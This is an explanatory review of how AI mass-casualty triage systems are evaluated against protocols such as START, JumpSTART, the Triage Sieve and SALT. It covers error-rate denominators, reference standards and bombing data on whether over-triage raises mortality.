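# Validating AI triage in disasters against mass casualty protocols

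## What mass casualty triage is and how its errors are counted

Mass casualty triage is the sorting of injured people by urgency when the responders present cannot treat everyone at once. Events that call for it, such as train crashes, bombings and building collapses, are called mass casualty incidents (MCIs). Ambulance crews in many countries sort casualties with a protocol, a fixed set of steps that ends in a colour-coded category. START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), which dates from 1983, is among the most widely used, and SALT (Sort, Assess, Lifesaving interventions, Treatment/Transport) is a later American design. Researchers now also build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that sort casualties, and mostly test them by comparing their output with a protocol's categories or with another record of who was truly urgent. The strength of this evidence depends on which record they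 choose and how they count the mistakes.

### Triage in a queue and triage at a disaster

In a hospital emergency department, triage determines who waits. Every patient eventually sees a doctor, so staff can check the initial triage decision against a full examination. *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, a study of Brazilian patients, counted an error whenever the level a nurse assigned on arrival differed from the level a physician assigned at the end of the visit.

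In a mass casualty incident (MCI), the aim of triage shifts from treating the worst injured first to giving the best care to the largest number, with priority for those most likely to benefit (Wisnesky, Kirkland and colleagues, 2022, *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel*). A German clinical guideline, *Management of mass casualty incidents* (Suda, Franke and colleagues, 2025), accepts that staff may have to set aside individualised care so that more people survive.

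The correct triage category depends partly on the casualty's condition and partly on how many responders are available. On a quiet night, a full trauma team would work for hours on a man with a devastating head injury who is barely breathing. At a scene with four medics and sixty casualties, those hours might save several other people, so a medic may rightly leave him and move on. SALT accounts for this by requiring the responder to judge whether a casualty is likely to survive given current resources.

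Most protocols use four categories: red (immediate), yellow (delayed), green (minor) and black (dead or expectant). Expectant casualties are still alive but unlikely to survive with the resources at hand, and some protocols give them their own colour, grey. Red is usually a small group. *Accuracy of Triage Systems for Mass Casualty Incidents in Live Simulations* (Marcussen et al., 2023) cites an average across real incidents of about 10% red and 49% green.

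Responders carry out primary triage at first contact, and it has to be fast; START allows less than 60 seconds per casualty. They usually begin by asking everyone who can walk to go to a collection point, which separates most of the green group at once. Secondary triage follows initial care, at the scene, on the way to hospital or at a collecting station, when there is time for more measurements. *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents* (Bazyar, Farrokhi and colleagues, 2022) reports that extra rounds of triage can reduce the number of people ranked too high, but can also increase the number ranked too low, and that they take time. *Sudden-Onset Disaster Mass-Casualty Incident Response*, a consensus study, still favours continuous sorting over a single fixed tag. A casualty's condition can change; someone bleeding slowly into the abdomen may look fine at minute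 five and be dying at minute forty, and a test that scores only the first tag will not show whether anyone noticed the decline.

### One hundred casualties

Researchers test triage tools by counting classification errors, and hope that fewer errors mean fewer deaths. A randomized trial would measure deaths directly, by using a tool at a randomly chosen half of a set of disasters and comparing survival. Suda and colleagues think it almost impossible to meet the requirements for such trials, and Marcussen and colleagues report that none exist.

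Suppose an incident causes 100 casualties, of whom 20 need immediate care. A triage tool tags 40 people as urgent, including 15 of those 20.

| | Truly urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged urgent | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Not tagged urgent | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of urgent people whom the tool identifies as urgent, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Specificity is the share of non-urgent people whom it leaves out of the urgent group, here 55 of 80, or 69%. Under-triage means placing a casualty in a less urgent category than the true one, as happened to 5 people here. Over-triage means placing a casualty in a more urgent category than the true one, as happened to 25. These counts are not in dispute, but researchers divide them by different totals when they convert them to percentages.

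| Error | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Under-triage (5 people) | the 20 truly urgent | 25% |
| Under-triage (5 people) | the 60 not tagged urgent | 8.3% |
| Under-triage (5 people) | all 100 casualties | 5% |
| Over-triage (25 people) | the 40 tagged urgent | 62.5% |
| Over-triage (25 people) | the 80 not urgent | 31% |
| Over-triage (25 people) | all 100 casualties | 25% |

All six versions are in use. A common rule of thumb accepts up to 50% over-triage and 5% under-triage, but Bazyar and colleagues repeat it without giving a denominator. Depending on the version used, the invented tool's under-triage is either at the limit or five times the limit, and its over-triage is either well below its limit or well above it.

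Real studies show gaps just as wide. *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team activation criteria in Sweden* examined hospital rules for calling out a full trauma team. Under the old rules, 50 severely injured patients did not get the full team. They made up 4.8% of the 1,037 patients who came in without one, and 53.8% of the 93 who were severely injured. A hospital manager who saw only the lower figure would not know that more than half of the severely injured patients had gone without the full team.

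The most useful figure for under-triage is the share of truly urgent casualties the tool misses, because it shows how likely the tool is to miss someone who is dying. Unlike the other two versions, it does not change when many lightly hurt people join the scene.

Over-triage is harder to count. Many researchers report it as the share of urgent tags that were wrong (the 62.5% above), for a practical reason. *Efficacy of a two-tiered trauma team activation protocol* notes that its Norwegian hospital treats about 3,400 people a year with minor injuries, a group that is hard to define and that hardly anyone would consider for a trauma team. Putting all of them in the denominator would make almost any rule look precise. The share of urgent tags that were wrong also tells a receiving hospital how many of the incoming reds will turn out not to be red, which it needs to know.

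But this rate depends on the incident as well as on the tool. If *p* is the share of casualties who are truly urgent, then

over-triage among those tagged urgent = (1 − specificity)(1 − *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity)(1 − *p*)]

The share of the invented tool's urgent tags that are wrong rises as truly urgent casualties become rarer. It is 38% when 40% of casualties are truly urgent, 62.5% when 20% are, and 79% when 10% are. Real incidents average about 10% red, while the staged exercises that Marcussen and colleagues reviewed ranged from 19% to 40%. A tool's red tags therefore look more reliable in those exercises than they would be at a typical disaster.

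Having more than two categories complicates the count further. In a German airport exercise, paramedics gave 520 tags, and 47 people got a red tag who should have had yellow or green. That is 34% of the red tags, 11% of the people who were not truly red, and 9% of everyone. Marcussen and colleagues converted the results to a common scale and got 13% over-triage, because they also counted 20 green casualties whom paramedics had tagged yellow. Their total therefore counts tagging a sprained wrist yellow as the same mistake as sending it to an operating theatre as red. Their conversion correctly treats a black tag on a casualty who should have been red as under-triage, but the total gives it no more weight than a yellow tag on the same person. For another study, they could not calculate an overall rate because the data were missing.

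Readers cannot compare published rates without knowing the denominator behind each one. Bazyar and colleagues give START's under-triage rate as 2% to 33%, pooling several studies without stating which denominator each used. Some of that spread may reflect real differences between the studies, and some may come from different denominators.

### Who was truly urgent

The arithmetic above assumes we know which 20 people were urgent. In practice someone has to decide, and the answers a study treats as correct are its reference standard. Wisnesky and colleagues reviewed 32 START studies, and about two-thirds did not name a reference standard. Nine used expert opinion, but five of those did not report who the experts were or how they had reached agreement. Marcussen and colleagues reviewed 15 live exercises. In seven, the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, and in three others the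 source of the answers was not reported.

The easiest standard to use is the protocol itself. Researchers mark participants against the category START gives each casualty. This suits a training exercise, where the question is whether people applied the steps properly, but it cannot reveal a fault in the protocol. Many triage systems do not allow for delayed deterioration, such as from internal bleeding, so an AI system that repeats the protocol's mistake on a slowly bleeding casualty is marked correct. Hospital statistics can have the same circularity. One formula in the Washington State Department of Health's *Undertriage Calculation Methods* (2021) divides by the number of patients who met the hospital's own criteria for a trauma team, so a badly hurt patient whom the criteria overlook is not counted.

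Expert consensus is an improvement when researchers develop it openly. Lerner and colleagues (2014), in *A Consensus-based Gold Standard for the Evaluation of Mass Casualty Triage Systems*, argued that researchers cannot calculate sensitivity or specificity until they agree on which patients belong in each category. They recruited 13 experts, interviewed six people to draw up candidate criteria, and held three rounds of voting. By the last round, agreement was above 90% on every criterion but one, which a final vote by email settled. This process produces a clear definition, but experts can still agree on something false, and those who judge invented casualties have no outcomes to check their judgments against.

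A third approach judges urgency by the treatment patients received. A life-saving intervention (LSI) is a treatment without which the casualty would probably die, such as a tourniquet or a breathing tube. Malik, Chernbumroong and colleagues (2021), in *Paediatric major incident triage*, applied the criteria of Lerner and colleagues to the records of 4,962 injured children in England and Wales. A child counted as immediate if they received any one of eight interventions within a time limit, such as a breathing tube within four hours of reaching hospital or a chest tube within two. By that test, 1,343 children (27%) were immediate. This standard reflects the treatment doctors gave, which may differ from what the patient needed.

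Researchers who lack detailed treatment records often rely on injury scores or on resources used. The Injury Severity Score grades the worst injury in each of the three most badly injured body regions and adds the squares of those grades. A total above 15 conventionally marks major trauma. The score measures how severe injuries are, which is only a loose guide to how urgently a patient needs treatment. In *Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury*, another Swedish hospital study, 102 patients counted as over-triaged because their scores were too low, but 21 of them needed an emergency intervention, so it makes little sense to say the trauma team's time was wasted on them. Days in intensive care reflect need more directly, but they also depend on how many beds a hospital has and how it uses them.

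Death is easy to record and seems objective, but it has two serious gaps as a standard for triage. It leaves out everyone whom treatment saved, the people triage exists to find, and it includes people whom nobody could have saved. Among the children studied by Malik and colleagues, 53 died, while 1,343 needed urgent intervention. The registry behind that study also excludes anyone who died before reaching hospital.

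The definition of major trauma can change the results a great deal. Lossius, Rehn and colleagues (2012) showed this in *Calculating trauma triage precision*, using 1,384 Norwegian trauma patients. They kept the patients and the hospital's decisions the same and applied eight definitions built from injury scores, death, the type of wound and intensive care. The number of patients with major trauma ranged from 132 to 641. Under-triage, as a share of those patients, ranged from 12.9% to 28.4%, and over-triage, as a share of trauma team call-outs, from 57.5% to 89.4%. Most of the variation in over-triage came from the two definitions that left out injury scores. The rates were much closer among the other six, so the problem seems manageable if researchers settle on one family of definitions. These were ordinary hospital admissions, and nobody has shown that the same holds at a disaster.

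Marcussen and colleagues would prefer a standard drawn from the records of real MCIs, with injuries and the need for LSIs documented, but would accept trauma registries (databases of injured patients treated in hospital) as a substitute. A registry describes patients whom a working hospital had the staff to treat, so it cannot be used to identify who should have been expectant when there was no staff to spare. For that group, they suggest using death within a set time. This is workable but ignores available resources, which are part of what defines the category.

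### Which AI systems are meant

The AI systems differ mainly in what they take in. Some are statistical models that learn from patient records and turn a few vital signs, such as pulse, breathing rate and level of consciousness, into a probability that the casualty needs an LSI or will die. Language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, read a description of the casualty and answer with a category. Robots and drones carry cameras and other sensors meant to detect breathing, bleeding or movement from a distance, possibly before any medic arrives. A drone that only helps people do the triage is not an AI triage system. In a 2018 trial that Wisnesky and colleagues reviewed, 40 paramedic students sorted ten actors using their own judgment, some students with a drone and some without, and both groups got every category right.

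If a model outputs a probability, someone has to choose the cut-off above which a casualty is tagged red. Lowering the cut-off reduces under-triage but increases over-triage, so a single pair of error rates describes the model at only one cut-off. A developer who reports only under-triage can make it as small as they like by lowering the cut-off. For example, a tool that tagged all 100 of the invented casualties red would miss no urgent casualties, but 80 of its 100 red tags would be wrong.

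## Protocols adopted on expert judgement, 1983 to 2011

When researchers score an AI system against a protocol, they treat the protocol's rules as the correct answers. Four protocols recur in the research: START, its children's version JumpSTART, the British Triage Sieve, and SALT. Clinicians and emergency services settled the rules of START, JumpSTART and SALT largely by judgement, and most of the testing came later. The four protocols put some casualties in different categories, so an AI system's score depends on which protocol researchers choose.

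### START and its versions

The fire department of Newport Beach, California, and the city's Hoag Hospital developed START in 1983, according to *START Adult Triage Algorithm*, a US government reference page. It is meant to find people who could die within an hour from a breathing problem, severe bleeding or a head injury. The responder works through four checks in order and stops at the first one that determines the patient's category.

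1. Walking. The responder calls for everyone who can walk to move to a set place, and tags them green.
2. Breathing. If a casualty is not breathing, the responder clears the mouth and tilts the head back to open the airway. A casualty who still does not breathe gets a black tag, and one who starts to breathe gets a red tag. Anyone breathing more than 30 times a minute is also red.
3. Circulation. The responder presses on a fingernail and times how long the colour takes to return, a test known as capillary refill. More than two seconds means red. The responder also stops any severe bleeding at this point.
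4. Mental status. The responder gives a simple command, such as "squeeze my hand". A casualty who cannot follow it is red. Everyone who remains is yellow.

Iowa VOAD's *START Flowchart Cards* (2022), a pocket card from a coalition of voluntary groups, shortens the last three checks to 30, 2 and "can do".

The walking rule sorts most casualties, and the argument for it is plausible. Lerner, Schwartz and colleagues (2008), in *Mass Casualty Triage*, point out that a person who follows an instruction to walk has enough blood reaching the brain and probably has a pulse at the wrist. The emergency physician Lavelle, in *START triage*, accepts that some people who can walk have serious injuries but thinks few of them will die within the hour. He wants responders to recheck the whole green group as soon as enough help arrives.

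In 1996 Benson, Koenig and Schultz replaced capillary refill with a check for a pulse at the wrist, the radial pulse. Cold slows capillary refill in everyone, and a responder cannot see the colour return in the dark. The government page credits the change with better accuracy, especially in cold weather. On a freezing night, a man with a broken ankle, a strong wrist pulse and a capillary refill time of three seconds would be red under the 1983 rule and yellow under the 1996 one. Benson, Koenig and Schultz also added a second stage, SAVE, for catastrophic earthquakes in which help is scarce for a long time. It uses further factors to estimate who can survive as the event goes on.

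Teaching materials differ in smaller ways too. The Los Angeles Fire Department's *START* (2003), a training text, assigns a red tag for an irregular wrist pulse, while Lavelle counts only whether the pulse is present. The Los Angeles text also assigns red to casualties breathing more than 30 times a minute and sends those breathing fewer than 30 times to the next check, but it gives no instruction for exactly 30. A paramedic will pick one of the two, but a programmer has to write the choice into the software, so a developer who reports agreement with START also needs to specify which version the software follows.

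START spread quickly. A US Defense Department programme that trained responders in the 120 most populous American cities used it as its triage standard, according to Kahn, Schultz and Miller's *Does START Triage Work?* (2009). The national training curricula for ambulance staff once named it as the method for mass casualties, according to *National Implementation of the Model Uniform Core Criteria* (2011), a concept paper for the Federal Interagency Committee on Emergency Medical Services (FICEMS). In a 2008 survey, 34 of the 40 states that replied either required START or JumpSTART or reported that one of them was the most common local choice.

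Kahn and colleagues found surprisingly little research supporting START, given how widely it was used. Their study of a 2002 train crash, which appeared 26 years after START, found heavy over-triage. They describe the study as the first to check any mass casualty protocol against the outcomes of all the victims assessed at a real disaster.

### JumpSTART and the Triage Sieve

A limit of 30 breaths a minute suits adults, but small children normally breathe faster. Dr. Lou Romig of the children's hospital in Miami developed JumpSTART in 1995 for children aged one to eight, and a modified version followed in 2001. It keeps the order of checks used in START. A child is tagged red if they take fewer than 15 or more than 45 breaths a minute, breathe irregularly, or have no pulse in the limbs.

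The largest change concerns a child who is not breathing. If opening the airway does not restore breathing, the responder feels for a pulse and, if there is one, gives five rescue breaths. A child who then breathes unaided is tagged red, and one who does not is classified as dead. Under START, an adult in the same state would get a black tag without any rescue breaths.

JumpSTART uses a four-point scale for mental status: alert, responds to voice, responds to pain, unresponsive. Summaries of the protocol differ on how to classify a child who responds only to pain. Family Practice Notebook, a reference site for doctors, puts the child in the yellow group if the response is appropriate. The comparison table by Lerner and colleagues limits yellow to children who are alert or respond to voice. A child who pulls away from a pinch but does not respond to speech could therefore be yellow or red,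 depending on which summary a developer copied.

According to *JumpSTART Pediatric Triage Algorithm*, another US government page, JumpSTART is probably the country's most common triage protocol for children, and formal review of its efficacy is limited.

The Triage Sieve, the British protocol, also begins by checking whether casualties can walk. Those who cannot are red if they breathe fewer than 10 or more than 29 times a minute, or if capillary refill takes more than two seconds. In cold or poor light, the responder uses a heart rate above 120 in place of capillary refill. The Sieve does not check mental status, so an unconscious casualty with normal breathing and circulation is yellow under the Sieve but red under START. START has no lower breathing limit, so a casualty who breathes eight times a minute, has a wrist pulse and can obey commands is red under the Sieve but yellow under START.

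The labels also differ. "Delayed" means yellow in START and green in the Sieve. A researcher who pooled British and American records by category name rather than colour would put people with sprained wrists in the same group as people on stretchers.

### SALT

In 2006 the National Association of EMS Physicians, with funding from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gathered experts to choose one triage protocol for the United States. At least two members reviewed each of nine existing systems, and the group concluded that none had enough evidence behind it. CareFlight, a short protocol that omits the breathing count, had the best support, but researchers had tested it only on emergency department patients. The group then built SALT from parts of the existing systems and filled the gaps with its own opinion.

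In SALT, the responder first sorts people by voice, asking everyone who can walk to go to a set place and then asking the rest to wave. People who lie still, and people with an obvious threat to life such as heavy bleeding, get the first individual assessments. Those who wave or move purposefully come next, and the walkers come last. Waving helps to distinguish a person with a broken leg from one too ill to follow instructions. Lerner and colleagues put heavy bleeding in the first group because someone who can wave may still bleed to death while waiting. They accepted that deaf people, very young children and some people with mental disabilities would be seen earlier than their injuries justified.

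This step settles only the order in which the responder visits people. Nobody gets a green tag for walking.

Before choosing a category, the responder gives each casualty any quick lifesaving intervention (LSI) they need. The permitted LSIs are stopping major bleeding, opening the airway, releasing trapped air that is compressing a lung, and injecting an antidote with an auto-injector. For a child who is not breathing, the responder may add two rescue breaths. Lerner and colleagues reduced the number from JumpSTART's five to save time and match the American Heart Association's resuscitation guidelines. The responder categorises a casualty who still does not breathe as dead.

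The responder then answers four yes-or-no questions about anyone who is breathing:

- Does the casualty obey commands or make purposeful movements?
- Is there a pulse in the limbs?
- Is the casualty free of respiratory distress?
- Is any major bleeding under control?

A casualty with four yeses gets a green tag if the injuries are minor and a yellow tag if they are not. If any answer is no, the responder judges whether the casualty is likely to survive given current resources. Casualties likely to survive get a red tag, and the others are classed as expectant and get a grey tag.

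The expectant category is the most demanding part of SALT because whether a casualty belongs in it can change while their condition stays the same. Lerner and colleagues illustrate this by comparing 30 victims and four ambulances with 30 victims and 16 ambulances. They chose grey for the category because blue, which some systems use, can also mark people who need decontamination. They wanted responders to be able to find expectant casualties again and give them resuscitation or comfort care once more help arrived. A first responder who feels unable to judge survival may skip the category and tag the person red until someone more experienced arrives.

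| | START (1996 version) | JumpSTART | Triage Sieve | SALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can walk | Green | Green | Green | Assessed last; any category possible |
| Not breathing after airway opening | Black | Five rescue breaths if there is a pulse; black if these fail | Dead | Black; for a child, two rescue breaths may come first |
| Breathing that means red | Over 30 a minute | Under 15, over 45 or irregular | Under 10 or over 29 | Visible distress, without a count |
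| Circulation that means red | No wrist pulse | No pulse in the limbs | Refill over 2 seconds, or heart rate over 120 | No pulse in the limbs, or uncontrolled major bleeding |
| Mental status that means red | Cannot follow commands | Unresponsive, or abnormal response to pain | Not checked | No response to commands and no purposeful movement |
| Expectant category | None | None | Blue, with no set threshold | Grey, depending on resources |

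The SALT group had little direct evidence, and several of the studies it found had tested training. In one, 109 responders scored 55% on a written START test before a two-hour class and 75% after it. In another, police officers sorted 80% of paper casualties correctly when they had written material on the Triage Sieve and its children's version, and 60% without it. These results show that people can learn the rules, but not whether the rules are right. Lerner and colleagues add that nobody knows how well a paper test predicts performance in the field.

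Some of the individual signs had better evidence. A CDC-sponsored review of the rules for sending patients to trauma centres found good support for low blood pressure, reduced consciousness, and a breathing rate below 10 or above 29. Two large studies of trauma patients suggested that whether a patient could follow commands was enough to identify those who needed immediate help. But these patients had ordinary injuries and reached hospitals that were not overwhelmed. SALT also replaced the breathing rate, one of the better-supported signs, with a quicker judgement about distress.

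Six professional bodies, including the American College of Emergency Physicians, had endorsed the concept of SALT by December 2008, before it was tested, according to *SALT mass casualty triage* (2008). The following year, *Pilot test of the SALT mass casualty triage system* (2009) reported a trial with paramedics in an airport crash drill. In *Use of SALT triage in a simulated mass-casualty incident*, Lerner, Schwartz and colleagues (2010) taught SALT to 73 trainees in a 30-minute lecture and had them use it the next day on staged scenes of 28 to 30 victims. In 2008, Lerner and colleagues had anticipated the complaint that SALT was one more unvalidated system, and replied that it combined what experts believed to be the best parts of the others. That is a reason to expect SALT to do at least as well as the other systems, but nobody had validated those either.

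### Three casualties, two answers each

Suppose four medics reach a collapsed building with 60 casualties, and one of them meets three people.

A man with a deep abdominal wound gets up and walks to the collection point. Under START he is tagged green, and no one looks at the wound until the green group gets its second check. Under SALT he waits too, but a medic examines him before tagging him. He obeys commands, has a pulse, breathes comfortably and has no major external bleeding, but his injury is not minor, so the medic tags him yellow. If he is bleeding slowly inside, neither protocol's checks will detect it at this stage.

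A woman with a broken leg is breathing 32 times a minute. She has a good pulse, follows instructions and talks easily. START tags her red because her breathing rate is above 30. SALT does not use a breathing count, so a medic who sees no respiratory distress will tag her yellow, while another might see distress and tag her red. The result therefore depends more on the observer under SALT than under START. However, a breathing count cannot distinguish fear from a collapsed lung. After the 2002 train crash, Kahn and colleagues found a passenger with a red tag and a breathing rate of 30 whom hospital staff described as anxious, and whose outcome met the study's definition of green. A seven-year-old breathing 32 times a minute and otherwise stable would be yellow under JumpSTART.

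The last casualty has a devastating head injury and is gasping. If the medic counts the gasps as breathing, START gives red whatever the breathing rate and pulse, because the casualty cannot follow a command. Under SALT, the medic opens the airway, finds that the casualty does not respond, and has to judge whether the casualty is likely to survive with the resources available, which START does not consider. With four medics for 60 people, the category is probably grey, but it may change to red if ten more ambulances arrive.

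START gives green, red and red, and SALT gives yellow, yellow and grey. An AI system that reproduced START perfectly would score three out of three against START and zero out of three against SALT. These casualties are chosen to expose the differences, and the two protocols agree on many others, such as a walker with a bruised arm or a person who does not breathe after airway opening. Wherever they differ, though, no tool can match both. If the protocols differ on a share *d* of the casualties, then

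disagreement with START + disagreement with SALT ≥ *d*

If START and SALT differ on 20 of 100 casualties, a tool that differs from START on only 5 must differ from SALT on at least 15. A developer could report 95% agreement with START, a competitor could test the same tool against SALT and find at most 85%, and both could be correct.

The mix of test cases can make this gap large. Nelson, Gabbard and colleagues (2025), in *Simulations for Augmented Reality Evaluation of Tools for Mass Casualty Incident Triage*, describe a test bed for headsets that help responders sort casualties. They call SALT the gold standard, and an expert wrote 20 patients to fit its categories. Four of the 20 are expectant, or tagged grey, because the team wanted extra practice on hard distinctions such as grey against red. START has no grey tag, so a tool that followed it could score at most 16 out of 20.

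The expectant category also makes test questions harder to write. If a vignette (a written description of an invented casualty) gives the injuries but not the number of medics, there is no single correct SALT answer for the person with the head injury. Even if it gives the number, a first responder may choose not to use the expectant category and tag the person red, so a scorer who accepts only grey is applying a stricter rule than SALT.

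### The Model Uniform Core Criteria

Because switching to a single protocol would force many agencies to change their practice, the SALT group proposed a list of features that every protocol should share, so that agencies could adapt the one they had. A 30-member workgroup, also funded by the CDC, began meeting in 2009, and *Model Uniform Core Criteria for Mass Casualty Triage* (2011) presented the resulting 24 criteria, which cover only primary triage of people in a defined location. FICEMS's *National Implementation of the Model Uniform Core Criteria* (2014) counts 15 that existing protocols other than SALT already used. SALT meets all 24.

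Much of the list follows SALT closely. A protocol must apply to all ages and have five colour-coded categories, including grey for expectant casualties. Responders must sort casualties using simple commands, give life-saving interventions (LSIs) before choosing a category, and assess every casualty individually once resources allow, including those who can walk. An LSI must take less than a minute and must not require the responder to stay with the patient. Responders choose between red and grey by judging whether the casualty is likely to survive given the available resources.

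One criterion in the 2011 text prohibits counting or timing vital signs and using diagnostic equipment in the initial assessment. START fails it because responders count breaths, and START also lacks a grey category. JumpSTART has the same faults and also fails on age. The criteria do not allow capillary refill as the only test of circulation, which is how the Triage Sieve uses it except in cold or darkness. Read literally, the ban on counting vital signs would also exclude a drone that measures breathing rate. But the text defines a provider as a person who assigns categories, and if the ban was meant to save responders' time, a sensor that counts breaths while medics work elsewhere is consistent with that aim.

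The workgroup labelled each criterion by its basis: direct scientific evidence, indirect evidence (from other situations or other kinds of patient), expert consensus, or use in several existing protocols. According to FICEMS, most criteria rest on indirect evidence and consensus. The last label means only that a feature was common. START was nearly universal in the United States, so a feature could have been included partly because START was popular, and Kahn and colleagues had found that this popularity did not come from research.

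Thirteen national organisations had endorsed the criteria by June 2011, when they were published. FICEMS later recommended that state and local ambulance services adopt protocols that followed them. Its advisory council argued mainly that disasters cross boundaries and that crews who meet at one scene need the same categories and colours. This is a strong argument for having a common protocol, but it applies equally to any reasonable protocol and is not evidence that the categories identify the right patients. FICEMS acknowledged in 2014 that there was no evidence on whether patients did better under a protocol that met the criteria than under one that did not. The workgroup had intended to revise the list as new evidence appeared, but three years after publication there was still no process or timetable for revision.

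## Whether over-triage costs lives: evidence from bombings, 1988 to 2007

The evidence suggests that over-triage probably causes deaths when it lengthens the queue for scarce treatment, but the over-triage rate alone does not show whether it has done so. Lerner and colleagues made a broader claim when they proposed SALT in 2008. They argued that the choice of protocol matters because over-triage in a mass casualty incident has a nearly linear relation to poor patient outcomes. That relation comes from the surgeon Eric Frykberg's comparison of terrorist bombings. If over-triage causes the deaths, a developer cannot make a triage tool safe by lowering its cut-off until it misses nobody, because the extra red tags would cause deaths too.

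### Ten bombings

Frykberg and Tepas (1988), in *Terrorist bombings. Lessons learned from Belfast to Beirut*, reviewed published accounts of 220 incidents with 3,357 casualties. Of the 2,934 people who survived the blast itself, 40 (1.4%) died later. This percentage is a poor measure of the quality of care, because most survivors of a bombing have minor injuries and are unlikely to die. Frykberg and Tepas therefore calculated critical mortality, the share of critically injured survivors who die. They could establish injury severity for 1,339 survivors, of whom 251 were critically injured. All 31 deaths among the 1,339 were in the critically injured group, so critical mortality was 12.4%.

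Over-triage averaged 59% of everyone hospitalised or evacuated. Across the major incidents, critical mortality rose with over-triage, which accounted statistically for about 85% of its variation.

*Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings* (Frykberg, 2002) presents data on ten incidents or groups of incidents. It defines critical injury as an Injury Severity Score above 15, and over-triage as the share of people sent to immediate care who were not critically injured.

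| Incident | Survivors | Critically injured | Over-triage | Deaths among the critically injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beirut, 1983 | 112 | 19 | 80% | 7 (37%) |
| Old Bailey, London, 1973 | 160 | 4 | 79% | 1 (25%) |
| Cu Chi, Vietnam, 1969 | 34 | 3 | 75% | 1 (33%) |
| Bologna, 1980 | 218 | 48 | 73.5% | 11 (23%) |
| Birmingham, 1974 | 119 | 9 | 57% | 2 (22%) |
| Buenos Aires, 1994 | 200 | 14 | 56% | 4 (29%) |
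| Tower of London, 1974 | 37 | 10 | 47% | 1 (10%) |
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | 597 | 52 | 37% | 5 (10%) |
| Craigavon, Northern Ireland, 1970s | 339 | 113 | 20% | 5 (4%) |
| Guildford, 1974 | 64 | 22 | 8.3% | 0 |

The correlation between over-triage and critical mortality is 0.92. In a straight-line fit to the table, critical mortality rises by about 4.6 percentage points for every 10-point increase in over-triage.

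Frykberg concluded that over-triage could be as dangerous as under-triage in a disaster because it congests hospitals. On an ordinary day, over-triage wastes money and staff time. After a bombing, many people with minor injuries reach the hospital at once. Surgeons and operating theatres are busy with people who could have waited, and staff may not find the few who are dying until it is too late.

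### Weaknesses in the comparison

The over-triage figures mostly describe hospital decisions. In Bologna, the 181 people counted as sent to immediate care were the 83% of survivors whom hospitals admitted, and the Oklahoma City denominator is also the number admitted. A woman admitted in Bologna with a broken leg counts as over-triaged even if she waited until everyone more seriously hurt had been treated. Red-tagging someone at the scene is a different decision, so Frykberg's line cannot predict deaths from an AI system's over-triage there.

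The same definition hides under-triage. Frykberg found no reported cases in nearly all the bombings with published accounts, but a critically injured man who lay unnoticed for two hours and then got a hospital bed would count as correctly triaged.

Some of the critical mortality percentages are based on very few people. The 25% for the Old Bailey and the 33% for Cu Chi each reflect one death. Elsewhere in the same paper, Frykberg reports three deaths among the Cu Chi survivors. If all three were critically injured, critical mortality there was 100%, and the correlation across the ten rows falls from 0.92 to 0.63. The Buenos Aires row also has a discrepancy. If all 14 critically injured people got immediate care along with the 47 whom Frykberg counts as over-triaged, the over-triage rate was 77%, not 56%, and the correlation rises from 0.92 to 0.94.

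Craigavon supplies 113 of the 294 critically injured people, but its row covers patients whom one hospital treated between 1972 and 1980, not a single event. A hospital that receives 339 people over several years may never run short of surgeons, so Craigavon's low critical mortality may reflect spare capacity more than accurate triage.

Distance to a hospital is an obvious confounder. In Beirut, which has the highest rates in the table, snipers hampered the rescue and many survivors had to travel to Germany, Italy or Cyprus. Six of the seven later deaths were among people rescued and treated more than six hours after the blast, and one of the 65 survivors rescued early died. Frykberg accepts that everyone has to be evacuated from such remote sites, so over-triage is unavoidable and triage accuracy matters less. But distance does not explain the whole pattern, because the correlation is still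 0.90 without Beirut and Cu Chi, the two remote sites.

The number of survivors does not explain it either, since Oklahoma City had the most survivors and one of the lower death rates. Injury severity might explain it, because patients with scores of 16 and 40 both count as critical but have very different chances of survival. In the Paris bombings of 1986, which are not in the table, the seven people who died later had an average score of 39.8. When a building collapses, more of the critical patients may be beyond saving, and the hospital may also be more crowded. The table does not adjust for this.

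Frykberg's rules for recording cases could also link over-triage to critical mortality even if delays harmed no one. Under these rules, immediate care for an expectant casualty counts as over-triage, and the death that follows counts towards critical mortality. An expectant casualty who is correctly left untreated counts as an immediate death and is excluded from critical mortality. If 20 critically injured people receive care and two die, critical mortality is 10%. If doctors also try to save two expectant casualties and fail, critical mortality becomes 4 of 22, or 18%, and over-triage rises too.

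All ten rows also describe explosions. According to *Prehospital Trauma Care in Disasters and Other Mass Casualty Incidents*, close to 29% of terrorist blast victims have an injury score of 16 or more, compared with 10% of other trauma patients. A train crash or an earthquake may put a quite different load on a hospital.

### London, July 2005

The London bombings of 7 July 2005 caused 775 casualties and 56 deaths, 53 of them at the scene. Responders gave 55 people priority for transport, and 20 people had critical injuries. If all 20 were among the 55, then 64% of those given priority were over-triaged. Three of the 20 died, so critical mortality was 15%.

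Frykberg's line predicts mortality of about 24% at that level of over-triage, or five deaths instead of three. A difference of two deaths is too small to count against the line. How the three people died is more informative. They had massive bleeding in the torso, a cardiac arrest on the way to hospital, and a severe brain injury. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports that the researchers who reviewed the response judged none of these deaths preventable.

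One hospital, the Royal London, received 27 seriously injured people and 167 walking wounded, and its resuscitation room was full within 15 minutes. Seriously injured patients arrived at a peak rate of 18 an hour. But only 17 patients needed surgery, and the hospital used 264 units of blood products in the first 15 hours, close to its normal daily use. The reviewers concluded that the deaths did not result from a shortage of resources and that critical mortality seemed unrelated to over-triage. They credited rapid management of the scene and repeated triage. Over-triage was lower where advanced medical teams had done the first sorting.

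London had 64% over-triage with no identifiable death from it, but the city has many hospitals, so the same rate might have a different effect in a town with only one.

### A simulated trauma system

Simulation lets researchers change over-triage while holding the disaster constant. Frykberg's 2002 paper mentions an early attempt in which Hirshberg and colleagues cut over-triage from 50% to 25% in a computer model of one hospital's disaster plan and found no improvement in outcomes.

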